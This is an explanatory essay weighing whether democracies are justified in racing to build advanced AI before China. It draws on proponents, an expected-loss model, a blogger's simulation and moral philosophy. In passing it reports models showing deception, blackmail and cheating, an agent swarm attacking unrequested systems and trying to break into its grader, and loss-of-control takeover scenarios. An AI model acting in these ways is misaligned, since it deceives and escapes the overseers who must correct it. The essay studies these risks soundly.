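# Is it justified to build risky AI because an authoritarian rival would otherwise build it first?

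## What is the argument for building advanced AI before an authoritarian rival?

According to the lesser-evil argument, advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic whoever builds it, but it would be worse if an authoritarian state built it first. A democracy would therefore be justified in building it, and even in hurrying to build it, despite the danger. The name comes from ethics, where a lesser-evil justification permits an act that would normally be wrong because the act prevents a substantially greater harm, as when a driver swerves into a parked car to avoid a pedestrian. The rival in this argument is nearly always China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

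Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most cognitive work. Writers usually call AI at the human level artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and AI far beyond that level superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

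Unlike earlier weapons, AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended, and humans could lose the ability to correct or stop them. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, a process Amodei compares to growing something rather than building it. Trained models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. Amodei thinks disaster is a real risk, though not inevitable, or even probable from first principles. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he points to an episode that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same defect.

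Proponents also argue that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how this is supposed to happen: AGI automates most labour, great numbers of AI systems working together speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority turns into military superiority. Some people also expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster still. A lead of a few months ordinarily matters very little because the rival catches up, but if an intelligence explosion happens, it might decide the contest permanently. The paper notes that losing would be far less frightening if the winner did not gain a decisive advantage, since the losers could resist together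 and eventually catch up.

### The people who make the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early, blunt case for building AI before China in June 2023, when he wrote on the website of his firm, a16z, that developing AI is "a moral obligation". He described the single greatest risk as China winning "global AI dominance" and the West failing to do so (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His essay ends with a call for American and Western dominance and the words "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023). But Andreessen differs from those who make the lesser-evil argument, who fear AI and want to build it anyway. He holds that AI has no goals and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. If he is right, the West runs no great risk by building AI, and his argument is only that the West should win something valuable.

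Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in detail in "The free world must prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 series Situational Awareness. He writes that superintelligence will give whoever leads a decisive military advantage, that China can compete for it, and that a dictator who had it could make his rule permanent. But he also fears what he calls self-destruction, and he thinks a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous situation. He wants the democracies to be far enough ahead that they can exercise some caution.

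Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the choice more starkly a month later in the *Washington Post*. He argued that either the United States and its allies advance an AI that spreads its benefits widely, or authoritarians use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option", he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI will rule the world, and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. He asked for tighter security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for developing and deploying AI. He told Axios (2024) that a "U.S.-led global coalition" was needed and that Washington was not treating the matter seriously enough.

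Amodei set out his own version of the argument in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which proposed that a coalition of democracies "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes those words along with his hope for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark says that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, call this strategy the "entente". By September 2026 Amodei was still arguing that not building AI would hand it to authoritarian powers, but he had added that building it too fast was reckless and that the leading companies should slow down.

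Official Washington also began to describe AI as a race, with more of Andreessen's confidence than Aschenbrenner's dread. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman, writing a month later, thought that this had not yet changed policy much, and that most of Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than superintelligence in particular. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its claim that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". By September 2026, Rendall and colleagues report, President Trump had reduced the argument to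 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Building, leading and racing

"We have to build it before they do" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not work well for another.

The most modest claim is that democracies should build advanced AI at all. Amodei's reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology* supports this claim. If one company abstains, he argues, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democratic world stopped or slowed, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He sees no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce a ban. If he is right, complete abstention by democracies would leave the rival to build it alone, but this doesn't establish how fast a democracy should go or how many months ahead it needs to be.

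A stronger claim is that democracies should keep a lead. This is Anthropic's stated position. Its statement on the Paris AI summit asked governments to ensure that "democratic societies lead in AI", and its paper *2028* (2026) goes into much more detail. *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It mostly recommends ways to slow China down: tighter controls on the export of advanced chips, and measures against "distillation", in which a laboratory trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Because a country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up, someone who favours keeping a lead can also favour developing AI more slowly than possible for the sake of safety, provided that the rival slows down by at least as much.

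Racing is the strongest of the three claims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country races to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI come primarily from the goal of going faster and arriving before others. They infer that such a country prioritizes avoiding anything that might slow its own development, including self-imposed rules, and slowing its competitors. Racing in this sense involves accepting less safety for more speed. The commission's recommendation fits the description, and so does Andreessen's call, in Wladawsky-Berger's account, to pursue AI with "maximum force and speed".

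Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count most leaders of the AI industry, including Altman and Amodei, as advocates of racing. That seems too quick, at least for Amodei's views as of 2026. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas the company expects an open-ended contest for advantage. But its position is closer to the racing view than this objection suggests. Amodei also fears a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and nobody can catch up. That would be a finish line by any ordinary standard, and Amodei wants to make sure that no authoritarian country reaches this loop first.

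People shift between the three claims because the claims share much of their evidence. For example, reports of AI surveillance in Xinjiang are a reason to deny China the best chips, and perhaps a reason for democracies to have their own strong AI. But they are no reason to skip a safety test unless skipping it would affect who comes first. The lesser-evil argument is hardest to make, and most needed, when it has to justify racing.

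### The national interest and the interest of the world

The argument is also ambiguous about whose good is at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the view that a country should race because doing so serves its own interest from the view that it morally ought to race because its victory would be much better for the world.

The national-interest version of the argument doesn't rely on any claim about democracy. Any opposing state with a decisive strategic advantage would be a grave threat, whatever its form of government, and a government with a duty to its own citizens has reason to get there first. On this view, the contest looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best if it races alone and worst if it holds back alone, so each races whatever it expects the other to do. Trump's slogan and "We win, they lose" both belong to this version of the argument.

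The moral version is harder to establish because it must consider everyone's interests, including those of the rival state's citizens and of people in countries with no AI industry and no vote in the matter, who would share the consequences if an American laboratory lost control of its systems. Amodei clearly intends this version when he writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's use of AI and have no voice in what their government does. So does Altman, who speaks of wanting a more democratic world. Aschenbrenner does not separate the two versions, arguing within a few pages that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the survival of freedom and democracy depends on it.

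Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aim their criticism at the national-interest version of the argument because it is less demanding. They say the same objections defeat the moral version, which treats racing as a lesser evil rather than merely a shrewd policy. That seems mostly right, because the catastrophes they have in mind would affect everyone. But morality sometimes requires sacrifices, and a country might conceivably have a duty to take a risk that is bad for its own citizens in order to spare the rest of the world a permanent tyranny. Conversely, racing could serve one nation well while exposing everyone else to a danger they never agreed to.

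### The moral version, step by step

With each step written out, the moral case for racing runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI is coming soon.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain decisive power over everyone else.
3. An authoritarian rival is trying to build it first, and is able to.
4. The rival's control of it would be much worse for the world than a democracy's.
5. The rival would be no more careful than the democracy about loss of control.
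6. By racing, the democracy changes who is first.
7. The risk that racing adds is smaller than the harm it averts.

Therefore a democracy may race.

Premises 1 to 3 correspond to assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find underlying the racing view in general. The rest turn a worry about national security into a moral justification. Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but if the rival were more careful, letting it go first would reduce the chance of losing control, which would count against racing. Premise 6 matters because a race that doesn't change who gets there first only adds danger.

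Proponents have put very uneven effort into defending these premises. They argue at length for the first. Amodei relies on "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. In January 2026 he thought that AI of the kind he describes could be one or two years away, though he allowed that it might take considerably longer. Expert forecasts vary more. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and add that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since.

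Aschenbrenner gives premise 2 his closest attention. He draws on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with military technology roughly 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. He expects it to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, with sensors that find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers. Amodei is more tentative, saying only that he is "not totally sure" nuclear deterrence would hold. His caution is warranted because China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, and the claim that AI could defeat them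 depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

On premise 3, proponents argue that the rival could build advanced AI first, but largely assume that it intends to. Aschenbrenner makes a detailed case that China could compete by producing good enough chips, building power stations faster than the United States can, and stealing the algorithms. But he writes of what will happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and says that he does not know the party's intentions but thinks it prudent to plan for an all-out effort. Anthropic has since been more definite. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on the company's behalf, said that the CCP seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, and the 2028 paper cites tens of billions of dollars of state spending on AI and chips. This is evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not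 yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first.

Premise 4 compares the CCP with the democracies, and its proponents argue against the CCP much better than they argue for the democracies. They point to the CCP's record of mass surveillance and repression. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also both note that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse or rebel. Replacing those people with obedient machines could lead to lock-in, a regime so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Aschenbrenner trusts freedom and democracy because they allow people to correct mistakes, not because he thinks democracies have better values. He says he does not know what the right values are. But he also writes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it, and he offers only the hope that the American constitutional tradition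 will prove strong enough. Amodei shares the worry, and ranks democracies with strong AI second, after the CCP, on his list of those who might misuse it.

For a long time, writers offered almost no argument for Premise 5. Aschenbrenner mentions only in a parenthesis that China might be less cautious. Anthropic's 2028 paper offers evidence, mostly about how Chinese laboratories test their models and how often those models refuse dangerous requests.

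Premise 6 gets the least support, and its proponents' own reasoning counts against it. Aschenbrenner insists that security at American laboratories is so poor that China can steal the key algorithms or a finished model. If so, faster American progress would speed up China too, and it would take better security to change who comes first. Anthropic considers chips the decisive factor. On both accounts, the most promising ways to stay ahead have little to do with a democracy developing AI as fast as it can. Both may offer excellent reasons for export controls and guarded data centres, but neither shows that racing changes the outcome.

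The whole moral argument depends on the remaining premise, premise 7. Andreessen can accept it without further argument because he denies that AI could turn on anyone. Aschenbrenner and Amodei need to argue for it, but neither compares the size of the danger from losing control of AI with the size of the danger from a rival building it first. Amodei grants that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. The tension gets worse the more firmly one believes premise 2, because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the state that built it if its makers lost control of it.

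## What must be true for racing to be the lesser evil?

Racing makes an AI catastrophe more likely to make an authoritarian victory less likely. Whether this is a good trade depends on a few quantities. Nobody knows their values, but putting them into one formula makes it easier to see which disagreements matter.

### The expected loss

Suppose either the democracy or its authoritarian rival will build advanced AI first, and let q be the chance that the democracy does. Let d be the chance of catastrophe if the democracy is first, and a the chance if the rival is first. A catastrophe here means that humans permanently lose control of AI, with results about as bad as extinction. Let T be how bad it would be if the rival were first and kept control of its AI.

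T measures how bad living under the rival would be, on a scale where a democracy's success is 0 and a catastrophe is 1. If T is 0.5, living under the rival for certain is as bad as a coin flip between catastrophe and democratic success. For anyone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, T is above 1.

The expected loss, which is the average badness of the outcomes weighted by how likely they are, is then:

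L = q·d + (1 − q)·[a + (1 − a)·T]

The first term, q·d, is the probability that the democracy builds the AI first and loses control of it. The rest covers the cases where the rival builds it first, which have probability 1 − q. The rival then either loses control, with probability a and a loss of 1, or keeps control, with probability 1 − a and a loss of T. Racing is the lesser evil if L is lower when the democracy races than when it holds back.

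The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| | q | d | a | Total chance of catastrophe | Chance of rival control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 + 0.14T |
| Holding back, rival keeps its pace | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 + 0.40T |
| Holding back, rival slows too | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.13 + 0.24T |

The first two rows show that hurrying makes each side 10 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe if it wins. The total chance of catastrophe rises by only 7 points, because racing also makes it more likely that the more careful side goes first. The chance of rival control falls by 26 points, so racing is better only if T is greater than 0.07 divided by 0.26, or about 0.27. Someone who thinks rival control would be half as bad as extinction should therefore race, but not someone who thinks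 it would be a tenth as bad.

Suppose instead that the rival responds to the democracy's restraint by slowing down too, so that the democracy still has a 0.7 chance of being first. Racing then raises the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points and lowers the chance of rival control by only 10, so the threshold for T rises to 0.9. Racing would be justified only if rival control were nearly as bad as extinction. Two people who agree about how bad CCP control would be could still reach opposite conclusions about racing, because they expect China to respond differently to restraint.

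The answer also depends heavily on how much risk racing adds. If it added 5 points of risk to each side instead of 10, the threshold in the original comparison would fall from 0.27 to 0.08. If it added 20 points, the threshold would rise to about 0.6.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that its advantage is growing. If so, modest safety measures might barely reduce the United States' chance of being first, though a long pause might still reduce it a lot.

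There are also many estimates of the chance of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%, and a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% risk from racing to superintelligence. But most such figures describe how dangerous AI is overall. The lesser-evil argument depends on how much more dangerous it is when developers hurry, and there is much less evidence about that.

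Proponents could reply that racing early creates a lead, which would give the democracy room for caution later and so lower d. That's a good reason to want a lead, but the lead lowers d only if the democracy eventually slows down instead of continuing to race to stay ahead.

### If nobody can control it

In the extreme case, catastrophe is certain whoever builds the AI, so d and a both equal 1. The expected loss is then q + (1 − q) = 1, whatever the values of q and T. It doesn't matter who builds the AI first or how bad the rival is, because the catastrophe would prevent the rival from ruling anyone.

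In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) thinks the race to AGI is close to a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He says most work on making language models safe trains them not to say bad things rather than not to want them, which could produce a deceptive model. He adds that the first AGI will probably be a hybrid of language models, memory, databases and other tools, and that research on controlling such hybrids is extremely primitive. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner share his fear of a takeover and differ only in predicting that they won't lose control.

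Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more certain. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the title's question with a flat no. They argue that good intentions don't help because developers don't know how to make an AI want what they intend. They compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, even though they neglected the manual. The research leadership of their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

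Who wins still matters at 90%, but only a little. If d and a are both 0.9 and rival control would be as bad as extinction, raising the democracy's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the expected loss by just 0.03. Racing would then be a mistake if it added much more than 3 percentage points of risk. If d and a were both 0.1, the same increase would reduce the expected loss by 0.27. The case for racing therefore weakens as the danger of losing control grows, even for someone who considers rival control as bad as extinction.

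A commenter on Tegmark's essay similarly argued that permanent authoritarianism requires somebody to stay in control of the AI. Its probability is therefore the chance that somebody does, multiplied by the chance of permanent authoritarianism if they do. Tegmark and his opponents might agree that authoritarianism is likely if humans keep control, and disagree only about whether they will.

Proponents such as Amodei reply that control is difficult but achievable. Noosphere89, a commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, defended this view by arguing that there are many possible ways to control an AI and only a few need to work. He proposed combining several imperfect safeguards and training models on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before or while the models become very capable. Tegmark answered that this plan contained no theorems and no numerical limits on the risk. Regulators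 already demand such limits for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour, and he thinks it would be crazy to launch AGI without them. Noosphere89 replied that high confidence doesn't require formal proof.

Tegmark seems right that nobody has shown AGI to be controllable, but that doesn't make d equal to 1, or even 0.9. A developer with no proof of safety might face a 20% risk. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Alexander reports that most people in AI safety put the chance of catastrophe at something like 5, 15 or 30%. If the risk is in that range, it still matters who wins the race.

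In the extreme case, where catastrophe is certain at any speed, holding back would only delay it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe it is that certain. Their book's central claim, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, is about an artificial superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Better techniques might lower the risk, and developing them would take time. Tegmark similarly wants to pause AGI until someone can show that it's controllable. Meanwhile, he wants to build "tool AI", systems that humans can control and that help with specific goals, such as discovering drugs. He expects that the United States and China would each regulate AI out of self-interest, as they regulate medicines. It is uncertain whether China would, and the same uncertainty about the rival's response moved the threshold from 0.27 to 0.9.

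### A published calculation

In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav tries to calculate whether racing is the lesser evil. The post is a dialogue between Abdullah, who wants to pause AI development, and Benjamin, who worries about China. Abdullah gets tired of arguing and proposes that they calculate the answer instead. He uses a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that draws a random value for each uncertain quantity many times and averages the results.

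The simulation values extinction at 0 and a future in which an international consortium builds the AI at 1. These were the average values of the main inputs:

| Who builds the AI first | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, with the United States not racing | 15% | 0.85 |
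| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

Niplav rated a Chinese future highly partly because extinction would be much worse and partly because an American government with such AI might also stop listening to its citizens.

To Abdullah's surprise, racing did better, with an average value of 0.754 against 0.722 for not racing. He then asked what would happen if the United States tried to persuade China to join a consortium, with China building the AI alone if the attempt failed. A 10% chance of success gave 0.748, slightly worse than racing, and a 20% chance gave 0.774, so niplav reported that advocating cooperation beats racing if it has at least a 20% chance of success. Benjamin finds 10% believable but 20% too high. But niplav tried only those two figures. With the same inputs, the two options break even between 12% and 13%, much closer to the 10% Benjamin finds believable.

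Racing won in this simulation even though niplav thought that a Chinese future would be nearly as good as an American one. The inputs put T in the formula above at only about 0.1 to 0.16. But racing adds no risk in the simulation, so it needs very little benefit to be worth it. The United States wins the race in about 53% of cases, so the overall chance of catastrophe from racing is just under 15%, almost exactly the chance that niplav gave for China building AI alone and unhurried. If that chance had been 11% instead of 15%, not racing would have come out ahead.

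Two other assumptions affect the result, the first against racing and the second in its favor. The simulation puts China about a year behind, but draws the two countries' arrival dates independently from ranges that span decades, so a one-year lead hardly helps. A reader suggested setting the Chinese date a year after the American one, give or take a year, and niplav agreed that this was better. The United States would then win about 84% of races, and the value of racing would rise to about 0.82. Niplav also assumed that China would certainly be first if the United States didn't race. If an unhurried United States instead had a one in four chance of being first, and still a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing and not racing would be about equal under the original dates. With the reader's method, it would need roughly a three in four chance.

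So the calculation gives little support to any particular policy. One reader called it false precision and suggested just ranking the possible futures instead. Niplav replied that a ranking without probabilities isn't enough to decide what to do. That's correct, and the exercise is useful because readers can inspect its inputs. But niplav personally put the chance of catastrophe at about 55%, far above the figures in the simulation.

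### What the calculation leaves out

The formula and the simulation both omit war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could cause one, because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles and so may misjudge who is stronger. A state might also strike first because it fears that a rival's AI will soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons. In the illustrative example, if racing brings even a 3% chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, and holding back brings none, the threshold for T rises from 0.27 to about 0.35.

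The quantities also depend on one another. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the assumptions behind a race also make it more dangerous, anyone who raises T because they expect AI to be overwhelmingly powerful should probably raise d and a too. Racing might also make the democracy less democratic, in which case a "democratic success" should be assigned a loss greater than 0.

The choice between racing and holding back also leaves out better options. A reader told niplav that a country can advocate a treaty while it continues to compete, and pause only if its rival agrees. If the advocacy doesn't weaken the country's position, any chance of success makes this better than simply racing, and the 20% threshold no longer applies. Niplav accepted that the analysis was aimed at people who favour a unilateral pause. Another reader suggested that a country with a large lead should use it to reduce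 the risk, and niplav conceded that a wider American lead and shorter timelines could reverse the result.

The rival's choices are a harder problem, because a single value of q does not show them. China may speed up because the United States does, or slow down if it expects the United States to do the same. Game-theoretic models, including the one by Roussel and colleagues, are meant to represent this by having each side choose based on what the other will do. Governments can also change course as they learn more, but the formula treats racing as a one-time decision.

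Finally, a catastrophe adds the same amount to expected loss, 1, whether the democracy or the rival causes it, and a risk counts the same whether or not the people exposed to it agreed to it. Many moral theories, however, hold that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent someone else from causing one. On such a view, racing could be wrong even when it has the lower expected loss.

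## Is it a justification that someone worse would build it otherwise?

If the expected loss is lower when the democracy races than when it holds back, a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would conclude that racing is justified. Other moral philosophers would also ask who bears the added risk, and whether those people have done anything to lose their protection against it.

### How much greater the averted harm must be

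Philosophers often approach lesser-evil justification through two imaginary cases. In the Trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Transplant case, a surgeon can save five patients only by killing a healthy person for his organs. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people think the bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. In her Tanner Lecture on the problem, Frances Kamm treats such pairs as a challenge for anyone who believes in a "side constraint", a limit on harming people who pose no threat, even for the sake of a greater good.

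Jeff McMahan, who writes on the ethics of war, calls people liable to harm if they have forfeited their right not to suffer it, for example by being responsible for an unjust attack. Harming people who aren't liable requires a lesser-evil justification, and many philosophers think the harm averted must then be substantially greater than the harm done. If it only had to be greater, anyone could justifiably kill one person to save two, and the right not to be killed would protect very little. The margin also depends on how the harm comes about. Saving five lives may justify killing someone as a side effect, but killing someone as a means, as a surgeon would by killing a patient for organs, might be wrong unless it saved a hundred or more.

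Racing endangers people as a side effect, so the margin need not be as large as the surgeon's. But racing endangers nearly everyone alive, and very few of them are liable, since almost all of them, like a farmer in Kenya, have no part in either country's AI programme.

A proponent could answer that the farmer benefits too. *Trolley Problem and Aggression* describes the philosopher Guido Pincione's proposal that a bystander may turn the trolley only if, beforehand, this is in the interest of each person it might threaten, because it maximizes everyone's chance of surviving. If racing improved everyone's prospects, even its eventual victims would have had reason to want it. Racing could improve the prospects of people in Taiwan, who might otherwise live under the CCP permanently. It is much less likely to do so for people who expect to fare about equally well under American or Chinese dominance,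 because it makes them more likely to die in an AI catastrophe and gives them little in return.

If a lesser-evil justification exists, it may require more than its proponents claim. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), Helen Frowe argues that people who have such a justification for harming some to save others are ordinarily required to act on it. She regards these as rescue cases, in which the duty lapses only if the rescue would demand too much of the rescuer. On her view, a democracy with a good enough case for racing would ordinarily have a duty to race, and a laboratory that slowed down on moral grounds might be failing people it ought to save. Critics of Frowe reply that the reasons for saving lives and for respecting rights can't be weighed so precisely, so turning the trolley might be optional if it saves five or six people and a duty only if it saves many more. I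 see no reason to expect greater precision in the AI case.

### The chemist and his replacement

The best-known case of someone being told that a worse person will otherwise do the job is in Bernard Williams's contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job puts a strain on the family that is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that refusing won't close the laboratory. The post will certainly go to another young chemist without George's scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is offering George the post partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

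Williams thinks a utilitarian must tell George to take the job, and must find the answer obvious, because George's family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this could be the right answer. He says it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". The utilitarian instead accepts what Williams calls negative responsibility, the view that I am as responsible for whatever I fail to prevent as for whatever I bring about. On this view, if George refuses, he is answerable for the extra weapons that the keener chemist develops.

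The utilitarian can also accuse George of squeamishness, of putting his own feelings ahead of other people's welfare. Williams grants that this is unsettling but denies that it adds a reason to take the job. The utilitarian is treating George's revulsion as an unpleasant experience to be weighed against other experiences, but for George it expresses his judgement that the work is wrong.

Williams was not an absolutist, however. In his companion case, soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. Williams allows that Jim perhaps should shoot, but objects to the idea that this is obvious. He also thinks a sensible person can reject consequentialism and still believe that any kind of act could be right if the situation were awful enough. So someone could agree with Williams about George and still think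 that a permanent, worldwide tyranny would be awful enough to justify racing, but they couldn't justify it only by pointing out that someone worse would build the AI otherwise.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He was much more sympathetic to consequentialism than Williams was, but he saw that the excuse, taken at face value, would permit almost anything, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. He cites people who defended British arms sales to South Africa by saying that another country would sell the weapons if Britain didn't.

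A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone acted like that. Glover thinks this question gives either the same answer as asking what one's own act would do, or a worse one. For example, a state in a nuclear stand-off that ignored how other states would react might disarm alone and be destroyed.

He prefers to look more closely at the consequences. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job instead probably wouldn't have done. Refusing on principle may make colleagues think less of weapons research, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly must keep up a pretence for years, which may make him less honest elsewhere.

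Glover admits that such effects don't always outweigh the case for accepting. He thinks an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to take the job, but a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. A leading AI company, or the United States government, is surely closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar point about an imaginary company that mistreats digital copies of human minds because its competitors would do the same. It argues that the company, as the leader in the technology, has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race.

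Companies might also claim that their own contribution to the danger is too small to matter. Glover answers this claim with a story about a hundred bandits who steal the lunches of a hundred villagers. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's bowl, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if a dozen laboratories together shorten the time available for safety research by a year, each is responsible for its share of that year, even if nobody would have noticed had it stayed out.

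### Where the analogy with George fails

Williams stipulates that George's replacement will get the job, but a rival's success in building advanced AI is uncertain. The United States could hold back and still be first, or race and lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no country is guaranteed to race, and they decline to say what a country should do if it were certain its opponent would race regardless. If the rival would have stopped or failed, a democracy that races has created a danger that nobody else would have.

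If George accepts the post, he also keeps the zealous chemist out of it, and the laboratory works more slowly. A new AI company needn't displace an existing one. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left, so Anthropic became an additional competitor. A state that races likewise adds a fast programme to whatever its rival is doing. George's reasoning would support taking over a dangerous project to slow it down, which is nearly the opposite of racing.

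The older chemist also seems to know the man he is worried about. AI companies have to judge their own virtues and their rivals' faults when a great deal of money depends on the answer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for a developer's belief that disaster is more likely if a rival builds the technology first, because the rival's safety measures are worse than its own. Several developers can believe this about one another, but they can't all be right.

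Finally, George did not set up the weapons laboratory. Williams warns that examples like his cut off questions about how the agent got into the situation. Pincione compares the government to a bystander facing dangers it did not create, but the leading AI companies, at least, helped create this one. They owe more to the people they have endangered than a bystander would. That doesn't show they should stop now, since a person who starts a fire may have to stay and fight it.

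### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

A democracy that races and loses control of its AI has caused a catastrophe, whereas if it holds back and the CCP imposes a permanent tyranny, it has failed to prevent a wrong that other people chose to commit.

Racing is much harder to justify if causing a harm counts more heavily than allowing one. In the illustrative comparison in the previous section, racing raised the total chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points. The chance that the democracy would cause one rose by 11 points, from 5% to 16%, while the chance that the rival would cause one fell by 4. If causing a catastrophe counts twice as heavily as failing to prevent one, rival control must be at least about 0.7 times as bad as extinction to justify racing, instead of 0.27 times. If it counts three times as heavily, rival control must be worse than extinction.

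Consequentialists reply that the victims would die whoever built the AI. Glover discusses the contrary view as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people usually suffer when someone keeps a clean conscience this way. He recalls the wicked old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover also suspects that we confuse judging acts with judging people. If Jim can't bring himself to shoot, we may admire his character and still think he made the wrong choice.

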